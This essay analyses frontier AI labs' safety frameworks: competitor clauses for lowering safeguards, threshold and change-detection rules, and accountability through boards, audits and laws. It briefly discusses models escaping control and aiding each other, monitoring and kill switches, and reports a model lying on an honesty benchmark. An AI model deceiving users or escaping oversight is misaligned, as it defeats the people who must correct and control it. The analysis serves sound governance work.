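GovAI observes that Anthropic's old policy started from strong safeguards and allowed the company to lower them, whereas the new policy starts from weaker safeguards and raises them if other companies do the same or Anthropic has a clear lead. The difference matters most when a company knows little about its rivals. OpenAI's clause requires the company to confirm that a rival is careless before relaxing its safeguards, so they stay in place while it is unsure. Appendix A leaves Anthropic free to continue without the stronger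 safeguards when it is unsure, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies.

The second scenario is especially hard to establish because it concerns every relevant competitor. If there were four careful competitors and Anthropic had an independent 80% chance of getting strong evidence about each, it would have only about a 41% chance of getting such evidence about all four. A single secretive company would prevent the commitment from applying.

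Anthropic has promised to maintain or improve its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons whatever rivals do. It can still justify going ahead with a dangerous model by arguing that its marginal risk is low. If it thinks the risk from the whole industry is high and relies partly on that argument, it must explain what it knows about competitors' models and safeguards, how the comparison affected its decision and what benefits it expects. It must also describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

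### Has anybody used a clause?

No developer appears to have announced that it was lowering its safeguards under a competitor clause. Anthropic removed its old exception without using it.

In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as the company's first model with Critical cyber capability and required stronger safeguards for it. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had to decide on its pause in training without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards, and that the pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage. If OpenAI did not know what standards its rivals applied, it could not have met the first condition of its own clause, so keeping its safeguards was the right way to follow the rule.

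Google's and Meta's comparisons are harder to check. Google can weigh a rival's weak safeguards among other considerations without separately announcing that it has relaxed anything, so outsiders may never learn whether the rival's model was the deciding factor.

### Three judgements about a rival

To lower its safeguards without adding to the danger, a lab has to judge that the rival's model is as capable as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own would not meaningfully increase the total risk. Williams and colleagues argue that each of these judgements is difficult, and find that the frameworks do not explain how companies would make them.

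Labs struggle to judge even their own models' capabilities, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. For a competitor's model, a lab may have only press releases and published test scores, which can be exaggerated or come from different tests. Companies can test each other's models directly, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done, but that requires cooperation. OpenAI has proposed a shared measure based partly on perplexity, or how well a model predicts text. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between labs and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning.

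A lab that overestimates a rival's model may lower its own safeguards, whereas people who overestimate an adversary, as American analysts did with Soviet missiles, usually build up their defences.

The rival's safeguards are even harder to observe. A company may keep some of them secret so that attackers cannot study them, or because they are commercially valuable. If a lab's testers get useful help with an attack from a rival's chatbot, they may conclude that it has no protection, even though the rival's staff have noticed the request and are about to close the account. Two companies can also get the same protection by different methods, so a rival's lack of a particular filter is weak evidence that its product is less safe. Anthropic and American officials could not agree on how well Fable 5 was protected even after both had studied the same jailbreak, and a competitor would usually know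 less than either.

Both judgements are much easier when the rival has published its weights. Anyone can then test the model for as long as they like, and the rival cannot watch what users do with their own copies.

How lowering safeguards affects total risk depends on the type of harm. For misuse, Williams and colleagues identify three conditions for total risk to stay the same: attackers must know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. The first two are questionable, and the third is unlikely because one model may be good at a step where the other is weak. A skilled criminal group can probably find and run an obscure model with public weights, but a novice is more likely to try a famous chatbot and give up if it refuses.

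Accidents are different because their number depends on how many people use a model. Suppose an unprotected chatbot gives seriously harmful medical advice to 1 user in 100,000 each year. A rival with 10 million users and no protection harms 100 people a year. If a lab with 50 million users removes the same protection, it harms another 500. The lab could claim that its safeguards achieve little only if keeping them would drive most of its users to the rival.

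The argument for lowering safeguards because a rival has is weakest when the risk is loss of control, since a rival's recklessness does not make the lab's own model safer. If each of two unprotected models has an independent 1% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is about 2%. The total risk may be higher if escaped models can help each other, for example by exchanging code.

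| Type of harm | How much do the lab's safeguards still achieve if an equally capable, unprotected model is available? |
|---|---|
| Misuse by skilled attackers | Probably little, if they can easily switch |
| Misuse by novices | Possibly a lot, if they do not know about the other model or cannot run it |
| Accidents | About as much as before, unless users would switch |
| Loss of control | At least as much as before |

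The argument also works fairly well for the security of model weights, at least against thieves who want to misuse the model. They gain little by stealing weights if they can download equally good ones for free. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers seems to let a company compare its model with open ones when deciding how much security it needs. It is less clear whether the company may use the same comparison for other safeguards.

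By this standard, Google is right to consider rivals' models when setting safeguards against misuse but not when setting deployment safeguards for automated AI research. OpenAI's clause covers all three of its main categories, including models that can improve themselves, where the argument for lowering safeguards is weakest. The clause's second condition should prevent OpenAI from lowering safeguards for those models, if the company judges the total risk correctly.

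### How often would a lab get it right?

If a lab makes each of the three judgements correctly 80% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all three right about 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

Some of those mistakes would not harm safety. If the lab wrongly decides that a rival is well protected, it keeps safeguards it could have relaxed. The dangerous mistake is to lower them when one of the conditions is false. Suppose the lab considers using its clause 1,000 times, and that all three conditions are true in 100 of these cases and exactly one is false in each of the other 900. In each of those 900 cases, the lab lowers its safeguards if it gets the false condition wrong and the other two right, which happens 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 of the time, or about 13%.

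| | Cases | Lab lowers its safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| All three conditions are true | 100 | 51 |
| One condition is false | 900 | 115 |
| Total | 1,000 | 166 |

About 69% of the reductions in safeguards would be mistakes, even though the lab is fairly good at each judgement. If the conditions were all true in half of the cases, the share of mistakes would fall to 20%. So a clause that allows reductions is more defensible if the lab considers using it only in unusually clear cases, such as when a strong model with public weights has been available for months.

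The figures may be too favourable to the lab. Williams and colleagues warn that companies may overestimate their own safeguards and underestimate their competitors', and that commercial pressure could make this worse. If the lab would save money by relaxing its safeguards, all three judgements are likely to be biased in the same direction, so making three of them gives less protection than the calculation suggests.

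### Sudden and gradual erosion

Competitor clauses can lower standards across an industry even if each company uses its own carefully. When several companies have them, one careless release can give them all a reason to relax their safeguards at once, so that the least responsible developer sets the standard for everybody.

OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it works only if companies can see each other's safeguards. Suppose two labs each have protection worth 100 points, but each can see only 90% of the other's. The first lab sees 90 and moves to 91, believing it is still the safer one. The second sees about 82 and moves to 83. The first now sees about 75 and moves to 76. Protection keeps falling even though both labs are careful and trying to stay ahead of each other. OpenAI's duty to share information would help, because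 a lab that learned the other's true level would stop lowering its own.

Standards can also fall so slowly that nobody objects. Suppose companies make ten decisions, and each raises the total risk by 5% from its level at the time. Every company can truthfully call its own contribution small, but the increases compound, so together the ten decisions raise the risk by about 63% (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63).

Williams and colleagues compare this kind of shared responsibility to the case of a worker who was exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each mining company could argue that the worker would have fallen ill even without exposure at its mine, but some courts would still hold all five liable. An AI company that had recognised a risk, protected against it and then weakened the protection because of a competitor would also find it hard to claim that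 the harm was unforeseeable.

A fixed baseline makes gradual erosion easier to notice. If companies agreed to keep total risk within 10% of its January level, one increase of 5% would be acceptable, but a second would break the limit by bringing the total increase to 10.25%. Some developers already use fixed dates to define dangerous abilities. For its High threshold in biology, OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021. For its threshold on new chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example baseline. A rival's new release cannot make a model look harmless under these tests, though it can still influence which safeguards the company thinks are worth having.

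OpenAI's four conditions govern when it may lower its safeguards, but they do not require it to restore them if the rival later protects its model. This omission hardly matters if the rival has published the model's weights, because the rival cannot recall them. But if the rival runs the model on its own computers, it might fix a weakness within a week, and the lab that lowered its safeguards in response would then be less protected than the rival.

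## How can a lab write a stable decision rule in advance?

OpenAI's competitor clause sets conditions for lowering safeguards but none for restoring them. A complete rule has to work in both directions. It needs five parts, and a lab that leaves one out will have to improvise it in the middle of an alarm:

1. The condition that calls for action
2. The evidence that counts towards it
3. The people who decide, and their deadline
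4. The response
5. The condition for standing down

### Karnofsky's tripwire

Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, explained how to write if-then commitments in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). In his main example, the condition, which he calls a tripwire, is that a model can advise a malicious amateur well enough to give that person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical or biological weapon. He describes the amateur as having a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, and suggests counting anything above 10% as a substantial chance.

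If a model has this ability, the developer may release it only in a form that reliably defeats determined attempts to get the advice. The developer must also store the weights where terrorists are very unlikely to reach them, because anyone who has the weights can undo the model's training to refuse. A developer that cannot do both should not release the model or even keep it.

The figures help to keep the rule stable. A frightened board and a relaxed one may disagree about whether a model is "dangerous", but they have less room to disagree about whether one amateur in ten would succeed. Unfortunately, nobody can run that experiment, since it would involve making real weapons. Karnofsky describes several substitutes, which get cheaper as they get further from the real thing:

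- Amateurs try laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest steps, using a harmless organism, and testers compare those who have the model with those who don't.
- Amateurs work with a human expert over a chat service. Testers learn which steps an adviser helps with most, and turn the conversations into quick questions for a model.
- The model answers written questions about chemistry and biology.

Answering questions is much easier than guiding someone through a laboratory, so a rule can start with a quiz, clear the models that fail it, and require a laboratory study of those that pass.

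Karnofsky also recommends a buffer, so that safeguards are due when a model gets near the tripwire rather than after it has crossed. The right size depends on how fast models improve and how slowly the lab reacts:

trigger = tripwire − monthly improvement × (months between tests + months to install safeguards)

Suppose the tripwire is a 60% success rate on a set of laboratory tasks, and new models' success rate rises by 3 percentage points a month. A lab that tests every three months and needs another four months to install its safeguards should start installing them at 39%. If the safeguards already exist, it can wait until 51%.

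Some dangers do not suit this method. Karnofsky thinks that harms which build up from many small incidents may be too hard to plan for, and that people may do better to respond to them as they appear. He also expects some important risks to be ones nobody has thought of, though a measure such as strong security for model weights would help against many of them. Changes outside the lab can also justify revising a rule. If governments controlled synthetic DNA so tightly that amateurs could not make biological weapons even with expert advice, a lab would have a good reason to move its tripwire even if its model had not changed.

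### Danger shown, or danger not ruled out

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, although it had not established that the model needed them. It had judged an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to be far enough below the weapons-related threshold that the older safeguards were sufficient. Opus 4 did clearly better on related test tasks, and some outside testers reported that it was qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic explains in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it could no longer rule out the need for ASL-3 and was still investigating.

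Anthropic's policy at the time required stronger protections for Claude Opus 4. According to *Activating ASL3 Protections*, a model needed them if it reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that it was sufficiently far below that threshold. The tests also made a difference, since Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4, evaluated alongside Opus 4, did not come close to the threshold. But the company had decided after releasing Sonnet 3.7 that its next top model would get the new safeguards even if nobody had shown that it needed them. It wanted to be ready and to start finding faults in the safeguards.

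The rules "act when someone shows the danger" and "act when nobody can rule it out" set a high and a low threshold for the probability of danger. The right threshold depends partly on the cost of the response. By the formula from the vaccine and aircraft cases, a lab should act at once if the probability is above (switching cost + lost use) ÷ (switching cost + harm while waiting). Suppose the harm while waiting is 40 units. If a filter costs 1 unit to introduce and 1 in lost use, the lab should switch it on above about 5%. If halting training costs 12 units and 12 more in lost work, the lab should halt only above about 46%.

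A lab that thinks there is a 20% chance of danger should therefore use the filter and keep training. The ASL-3 safeguards were more like the filter. Anthropic had already built them, they added only moderately to its computing costs, and the new classifiers blocked a narrow range of requests, at first only those about biological weapons. This also suggests an answer to the grey-zone argument, that a lab may spend years unable to show either safety or danger. A rule can require light measures when there is doubt and more burdensome ones when the evidence of danger is stronger. The grey-zone argument still applies where the only adequate safeguard is very burdensome.

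Anthropic added that it might remove the ASL-3 safeguards if it concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold, but it set no date or standard of proof for deciding this. Nine months later, its studies had not settled whether the model was below the threshold, and the company has since promised to maintain or improve its protection against such weapons.

### Two thresholds

Under a two-threshold rule, a lab might tighten access when the probability of a real threat reaches 20% and relax it only when the probability falls below 5%. Restrictions that begin on weak evidence and end only on strong evidence can last a long time. A lab may want that, but it should make the choice deliberately.

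The lab that began with a 10% chance of a criminal group went to 25% after one serious incident. A quiet year should then divide the odds by seven, because a year without an incident had a 10% chance if the group existed and a 70% chance if it didn't. If incidents are equally likely in every month, the estimate falls like this:

| Quiet months since the incident | Estimate | One threshold at 20% | Thresholds at 20% and 5% |
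|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | Restricted | Restricted |
| 2 | 19% | Open | Restricted |
| 6 | 11% | Open | Restricted |
| 12 | 4.5% | Open | Open |

With one threshold, the lab lifts its restrictions after two months and has to reimpose them if there is another incident soon after. Customers would find it hard to plan around this, and an attacker could wait for the restrictions to end. The two-threshold rule avoids most of these reversals but keeps restrictions in place for about ten more months. If each month of restrictions does a lot of harm and switching does little, the two thresholds should be closer together.

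The lower threshold also has to be reachable. Suppose a lab's best study clears 90% of harmless models but also 30% of dangerous ones. If the lab estimates a 25% chance that a model is dangerous, one study clearing the model would lower that estimate to 10%, and a second, independent one would lower it to 3.6%. If each study takes six months and the lab replaces its model every three months, no model will qualify while it is still in use. A lab can work this out when it writes the rule, and either pay for better studies or admit that the safeguard is permanent.

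### The colour-coded terror alert

From 2002 to 2011 the United States rated the risk of terrorism on a public scale of five colours, from green to red. The rating began at yellow, the middle level, and never went lower. In 2009 the Homeland Security Secretary asked a group of officials and experts, the Homeland Security Advisory System Task Force, to review the scale. The group complained that the level "more easily moves up than comes down."

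The Department of Homeland Security's list of changes gives a more mixed picture. The first five orange alerts covered the whole country, and each ended within 10 to 30 days. Officials often explained that a dangerous period, such as a holiday or an anniversary, had passed. A later alert for financial firms in New York, New Jersey and Washington lasted 101 days. It ended partly because those areas now had permanent protection, so many of the precautions stayed. In August 2006 the department raised the alert level for all flights to orange, and it was still orange in December 2010, according to the department's *Homeland Security Advisory System* (2010). The level came down fairly easily when the warning had a natural end, but otherwise it got stuck. A dangerous ability in an AI model has no natural end, so an alert about one could get stuck too.

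The scale also lacked other parts of a good rule. The political scientists Shapiro and Cohen point out in *Color Bind* (2007) that the president's directive did not define a "high" or "severe" risk, though a government plan from January 2001 had described what intelligence would trigger each of its levels. The designers expected other agencies to decide within twelve months what they would do at each colour, but the agencies were busy and never did. Bruce Schneier contrasts this in *Modifying the Color-Coded Threat Alert System* with the American military's DEFCON scale, where units have specific tasks whenever the level changes. By August 2004, 38% of likely voters thought the government might be using the alerts for political reasons.

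The task force wanted any raised alert to end automatically after 15 days unless credible intelligence supported keeping it. William Webster, a co-chair of the group, explained that those who wanted to keep the alert should have to justify it (Homeland Security Advisory Council, *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009*, 2009). The system that replaced the colour-coded alerts in 2011 gives each alert an expected expiry date, which the Secretary can extend (Sacramento County, *The National Terrorism Advisory System (NTAS)*).

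An expiry date conflicts with a two-threshold rule because it ends safeguards automatically, while the rule puts the burden on those who want to relax them. Expiry suits a warning about a particular plot, because intelligence becomes a poorer guide to terrorists' current plans as it ages. It would be reckless to let safeguards expire on a model that can help people make weapons, since the model keeps that ability. A lab can still use deadlines to require regular reviews. For example, someone might have to state the current estimate and the evidence for it every 30 days, and the safeguards would stay unless the estimate had fallen below the lower threshold.

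### Detecting a slow change

The calculation for the criminal group assumed that it had either been there all along or had never existed. In reality a group could start using the model at any time. The cumulative-sum test, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, is a way to detect a change of this sort. As Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, explain, the first step is to calculate a log-likelihood ratio for each period's evidence:

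log-likelihood ratio = ln(probability of the evidence after a change ÷ probability of the evidence without one)

The ratio is positive if the evidence is more likely after a change and negative if it is less likely. Staff add each ratio to a running total, reset the total to zero whenever it would go negative, and act when it reaches a limit, h:

new total = max(0, old total + log-likelihood ratio)

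Imagine that a lab audits a random sample of conversations every month and scores how much attack planning it finds. Normal months average 0, with a standard deviation of 1. If a criminal group arrives, the average rises to 1. When the scores follow a bell curve, the log-likelihood ratio is simply the score minus 0.5. Here the group arrives at the start of month 4:

| Month | Score | Log-likelihood ratio | Running total |
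|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 (reset) |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | −0.8 | −1.3 | 0 (reset) |
| 4 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| 7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.8 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 3.8 |
| 9 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 4.7 |

Month 2 looks worse than month 4, and no single month is bad enough to convince anyone. But with h at 4.6, the test raises an alarm in month 9.

The reset keeps a run of normal months from delaying the detection of a new danger. Without the reset, twenty normal months would bring the total to about −10. The group would then have to supply 14.6 units of evidence instead of 4.6, which would take about 29 months.

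Raising h makes false alarms rarer but detection slower. If h is 4.6, the natural logarithm of 100, false alarms come on average no more than once in about 100 periods. After a real change, the delay is roughly h divided by the average evidence per period. For the group in the example, the evidence grows by an average of 0.5 units a month, so detection should take roughly nine months, though it took six. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), the mathematician Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that no test can have a much shorter worst-case delay than Page's when false alarms must be very rare.

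### Is nine months too slow?

Nine months is probably too long for a frontier lab. In September 2026, Amodei feared that groups of AI agents could do enormous damage within 6 to 12 months. A lab may also replace its model more than once before the alarm sounds.

The nine-month detection time applies to a small change visible only as slightly worse audits. A piece of evidence that is 100 times as likely after a change adds 4.6 units by itself, so the lab would act on it at once. The false-alarm figure is a guaranteed minimum, and the true average in this example is about one false alarm every 600 months. A lab that could accept one false alarm every 100 months could lower h to about 2.8 and would detect the group in about six months.

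Checking every week would not help much, because a week contains only about a quarter of a month's evidence. The lab needs more evidence per month, which it can get by auditing more conversations or writing better tests. These are the approximate delays:

| Limit (h) | False alarms, at most | Delay at 0.5 units a month | Delay at 2 units a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | One in 10 months | 5 months | 1 month |
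| 4.6 | One in 100 months | 9 months | 2 months |
| 6.9 | One in 1,000 months | 14 months | 3 months |

A lab can also use two limits. For example, it could investigate at 2.3 and restrict access at 4.6. The first limit can be lower because a false alarm that leads only to an investigation does little harm. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends a similar first step in medicine, where one AI system may judge another's work. It proposes a cumulative-sum chart of how often clinicians disagree with the AI judge. If the chart crosses its limit, staff review both systems and the mix of patients rather than simply switching off the judge, because it may be blocking unsafe outputs.

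The review matters because a chart of incidents can rise even when the models have not changed. When labs searched their records harder in 2026, they found more incidents, and on a simple chart of disclosures the extra searching would have looked like a change in the models. Incident data are also poor. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that AI has no standard way of classifying incidents and no widely used system for collecting near misses. A lab can partly avoid both problems by charting the results of its own audits, using a fixed audit method and sample size. The chart should not replace capability tests, since a new model may gain a dangerous ability all at once.

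### Planning for a warning shot

A warning shot, an incident that reveals a larger danger without itself being a catastrophe, leaves little time to invent a response. Chatham House, a British research institute, argues that crises more often activate existing plans than produce new ones. It cites an American-led proposal to reduce the use of hydrofluorocarbons, a group of industrial gases. The proposal had been drafted years before governments agreed on it in 2016. Similarly, after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, governments adopted two treaties on nuclear accidents within five months, helped by an international agency that already had the experts to draft them.

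Chatham House recommends that governments have emergency powers that start automatically under defined conditions, with courts and transparency rules to prevent abuse. American officials had no such system when they suspended Fable 5. For developers, Chatham House recommends circuit breakers, which interrupt a model when it produces certain dangerous outputs, and kill switches, which shut the system down. It also recommends that decision-makers rehearse emergencies. A lab that has never practised switching off its main product may discover during an emergency that many of its own security tools depend on it.

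The hard part is deciding beforehand what will count as a warning shot. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* proposes that developers act as though they had written their rules a few years ago. Its example is an imagined 2020 rule that companies would pause if a model showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour, and it argues that models have already met such conditions. This is a fair warning that people easily get used to things that would once have frightened them. But "what looks like deceptive behaviour" is a loose condition, and a weak model in a contrived test could meet it without endangering anyone. A better condition would specify both the behaviour and the harm that the model could do with it. Keeping the old rule on file, with its date, would also show whether the lab later relaxed it because of evidence or because people had got used to the behaviour.

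China has a general framework for emergencies that a lab could use as a checklist. Its Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases, and a Chinese standards committee applied them to generative AI in guidelines issued in September 2025. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, suggest measures for each phase, including these:

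| Phase | Measures |
|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Set capability thresholds with safeguards for each, and open channels to officials and other labs |
| Monitoring and early warning | Test models regularly and watch for suspicious requests |
| Response and rescue | Fix the fault, restrict or suspend the model, and report the incident |
| Recovery and reconstruction | Investigate without blame, update the policy, and rehearse past incidents |

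Zhang and colleagues find that the core of a safety framework fits the first two phases. A lab that relies on its framework alone may therefore be well prepared to notice an emergency but poorly prepared to handle what follows. Their list also has no condition for restoring a suspended model, so the lab would have to write one. The Chinese system also has gaps. Existing rules deal mostly with harmful content and ordinary security problems, and none of the three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments has published the framework it promised.

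### A complete rule

The percentages of a two-threshold rule and the running total of a cumulative-sum test can go on one scale. Suppose a lab never lets its estimate of a threat fall below 0.25%, because a new group could always appear. Holding the estimate at this floor does the same job as resetting the total to zero. Going from 0.25% to 20% multiplies the odds by about 100, so it takes 4.6 units of evidence. An estimate of 5% corresponds to a total of about 3.0. The lab could then adopt this rule:

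| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Condition | An organised group is getting serious help with cyberattacks from the model |
| Evidence | Monthly audits, credible reports of attacks, and the lab's own investigations, with the weight of each type fixed beforehand. Further coverage of the same incident adds nothing |
| Decision | The head of security acts within 24 hours. A panel of three, including one outsider, reviews the decision within 14 days, and the limits stay if it fails to meet |
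| Response | At 2.3, investigate. At 4.6, allow only verified users to do security work with the model |
| Standing down | Lift the limits when the total falls below 3.0. The panel checks every 30 days. If a piece of evidence proves false, remove it and lift any limits that depended on it |
| Surprises | For a danger not covered here, the head of security may impose limits for 14 days while the panel writes a rule |

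The two defaults differ on purpose. If the panel does nothing, limits that meet the written standard continue, while limits set in response to a surprise expire, because nobody has yet agreed on a standard for them. Whether the lab would obey the rule under pressure is a separate question.

The first case is a false alarm. On a Monday in January, when the total is zero, a newspaper reports that criminals used the lab's model to break into a bank. On the lab's list, a credible but unchecked report counts for 2.5 units, so the lab begins an investigation. On Tuesday four more newspapers repeat the story and several directors demand that the lab withdraw the model, but the total stays at 2.5. On Thursday a hospital reports what seems to be a separate attack, with weaker signs that the model was involved. This report adds 2.2 units, bringing the total to 4.7, and by Friday the lab lets only verified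 users do security work with the model.

The following Wednesday, investigators obtain records from both victims and find that the attackers used another company's model. The lab removes both pieces of evidence, the total returns to zero, and the limits end that day, after less than a week. Without the clause about false evidence, the lab might have kept the limits until later audits brought the total below 3.0, though it had never had a good reason to impose them.

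The real alarm starts in March, when the audit finds slightly more attack planning than usual and adds 1.3 units. Another 1.2 in April brings the total to 2.5. There has been no known attack or news story, and the directors are not worried. The investigation finds 40 accounts that share payment details, each asking for a different piece of the same attack. This adds 3.0, for a total of 5.5, or a probability of about 38%. The head of security limits access the same day, closes the accounts and warns the intended target. The panel confirms the limits nine days later.

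A clean audit is about half as likely if the group is still active, so each one subtracts 0.7 from the total. The total falls to 4.8 in May, 4.1 in June, 3.4 in July and 2.7 in August, when the lab lifts the limits. With a single threshold of 4.6, the lab would have lifted them in June, and a group that had paused for two months could have come back with new accounts.

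## What makes an advance commitment hold?

The lab in the last example wrote its rule before anyone was worried. In July, when the total has fallen only to 3.4 and a large customer is complaining, the directors may want to lift the limits a month early. The rule will hold only if the directors have something to lose by breaking it and somebody will notice if they do.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, applies the political scientist Mark Bovens's test of accountability. Outsiders must be able to see what an organisation does, and a competent body must be able to make it justify its conduct and impose consequences. Rost thinks the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) meets all three conditions in regulating AI medical devices, partly because it can recall a device. AI developers face much weaker pressure to follow their frameworks, and much of that pressure consists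 only of information.

### Public embarrassment

In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a framework with an unusually exact limit. The company said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on the test. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. A later model lied 49% of the time, just under the limit.

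The exact figure let anyone who compared the score with the framework see the conflict, and it may have encouraged xAI to get the later model under 50%. But the criticism came after the release, and xAI had an answer ready. Embarrassment probably works only when the wording of the promise leaves a company no excuse, and works best on a company that markets itself as careful.

Scorecards apply this pressure more regularly. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven experts graded nine companies using 37 indicators. They worked from public evidence up to 3 June and from survey answers that five of the companies supplied. These are the grades for five of the nine:

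| | Overall | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C− |
| xAI | F | D |

The index also reports that the first four had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Yet Anthropic ranked first with a C+, the same grade it had received the previous winter, a few months before it removed its pause commitment. A company can keep its place in a ranking if its competitors weaken their commitments too. The grades average expert opinions, and the institute does not publish the individual marks. One of the seven experts founded Encode, an advocacy group whose general counsel has publicly accused OpenAI of ignoring its framework.

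### Reasons on the record

A change log stops a company from quietly replacing a promise and later denying that it made the original. If the log also gives reasons, outsiders can ask whether the company got new evidence, found a mistake or simply changed its mind.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that some companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification. They scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the top scorer on each criterion would have scored 51% overall, so an unrealistic standard does not fully explain the low scores.

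These figures measure what companies wrote down, and a company may follow a framework that scored 8% or ignore one that scored 34%. Gallagher's examples bear more directly on compliance, but they can't show how common violations are, because Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that looks for violations. Measuring that would require listing every occasion on which a framework required a company to act and checking how often the company did.

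Anthropic's log for July 2026 shows why stated reasons are useful. The company had promised to share unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who have regular clearance, but it reduced this to at least 200 employees, saying that some material was too sensitive to circulate so widely in a growing company. A critic can reply that fewer people will now be able to spot a misleading report, and can dispute whether 200 is enough. If Anthropic had cited only "improvements to governance", few outsiders would have known there was anything to discuss.

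A company can get around a change log by describing a real change as a clarification. It can also reinterpret the text without editing it, which leaves nothing to log.

### Boards and staff

Executives cannot rewrite a policy on impulse if changes need the board's approval. Anthropic seeks approval from its board and advice from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and it promises to publish each new version by the day it takes effect. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the company's legal duties, sets out a looser process. OpenAI's lawyers oversee changes, and the company presents the important ones to a board committee "for oversight", which may not mean approval. It publishes its reasons within 30 days of the update.

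A board can block only the changes that are brought to it. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer decides how to interpret the policy and can choose a convenient interpretation without a board vote. The same officer helps to propose amendments, oversees how staff carry out the policy and receives reports of violations. Anthropic has tried to limit this conflict of interest. Staff can report violations to an executive who does not answer to the officer, at least one board member can receive complaints about the officer, and the board gets a summary of all reports every quarter.

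When Stelling and colleagues examined twelve developers' safety frameworks, only Anthropic had documented a post resembling that of an executive risk officer, and seven companies scored zero for internal audit. Even a well-informed board may share the executives' fear of falling behind and approve whatever they ask for.

Staff can report violations that outsiders would not see, such as a skipped test. Anthropic promises to protect people who make such reports, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop employees raising safety concerns. A good policy may not be enough, however. The Future of Life Institute rates Meta's whistleblowing policy as reasonable but thinks the company undermines it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

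California's AI safety law, SB 53, further protects covered employees by letting them report violations or serious dangers to the attorney general or federal regulators without retaliation, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says that New York's equivalent, the RAISE Act, has no such protection. In either state, employees can expose a company that breaks a rule, but they have little to report if it openly changes the rule first.

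### Outside audit

Some disputes are about facts that only the company knows. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for difficult problems. Deep Think scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, which it had already evaluated. Google later added that it had carried out further safety evaluations. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on this new model.

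An auditor with access to Google's records could have found out which model it was. Anthropic has promised to commission an outside review of its compliance about once a year. The reviewers will check whether the company followed its main procedures, such as publishing reports on time, but they will not judge whether its decisions were right.

An audit is also only as demanding as the rules the auditor checks against. Gallagher points out that a company can write a framework that is easy to pass, and contrasts this with accounting, where companies do not write their own rules. In the United States, an independent board writes the accounting rules and a federal regulator oversees the board. AI has no equivalent yet. The policy analyst Dean Ball has argued that it may be too early for politicians to set fixed standards, because the technology is changing fast. An independent technical body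 could revise standards more quickly than a legislature, though it would still need enough expertise to judge which ones make sense.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework (*Business and Professions Code* section 22757.12). The framework must cover ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, security and how the developer will update the framework. Developers choose their own thresholds and safeguards. A California State Assembly analysis noted that an earlier draft prescribed no particular standards for these frameworks, and the final section doesn't either.

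The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has almost the same wording but requires developers to describe their approach "in detail". It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The European Union's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company that signs must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that its model has not reached. It must add a safety margin and proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable. However, the company still proposes the levels and explains what it considers acceptable. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the Commission could begin enforcing the underlying rules.

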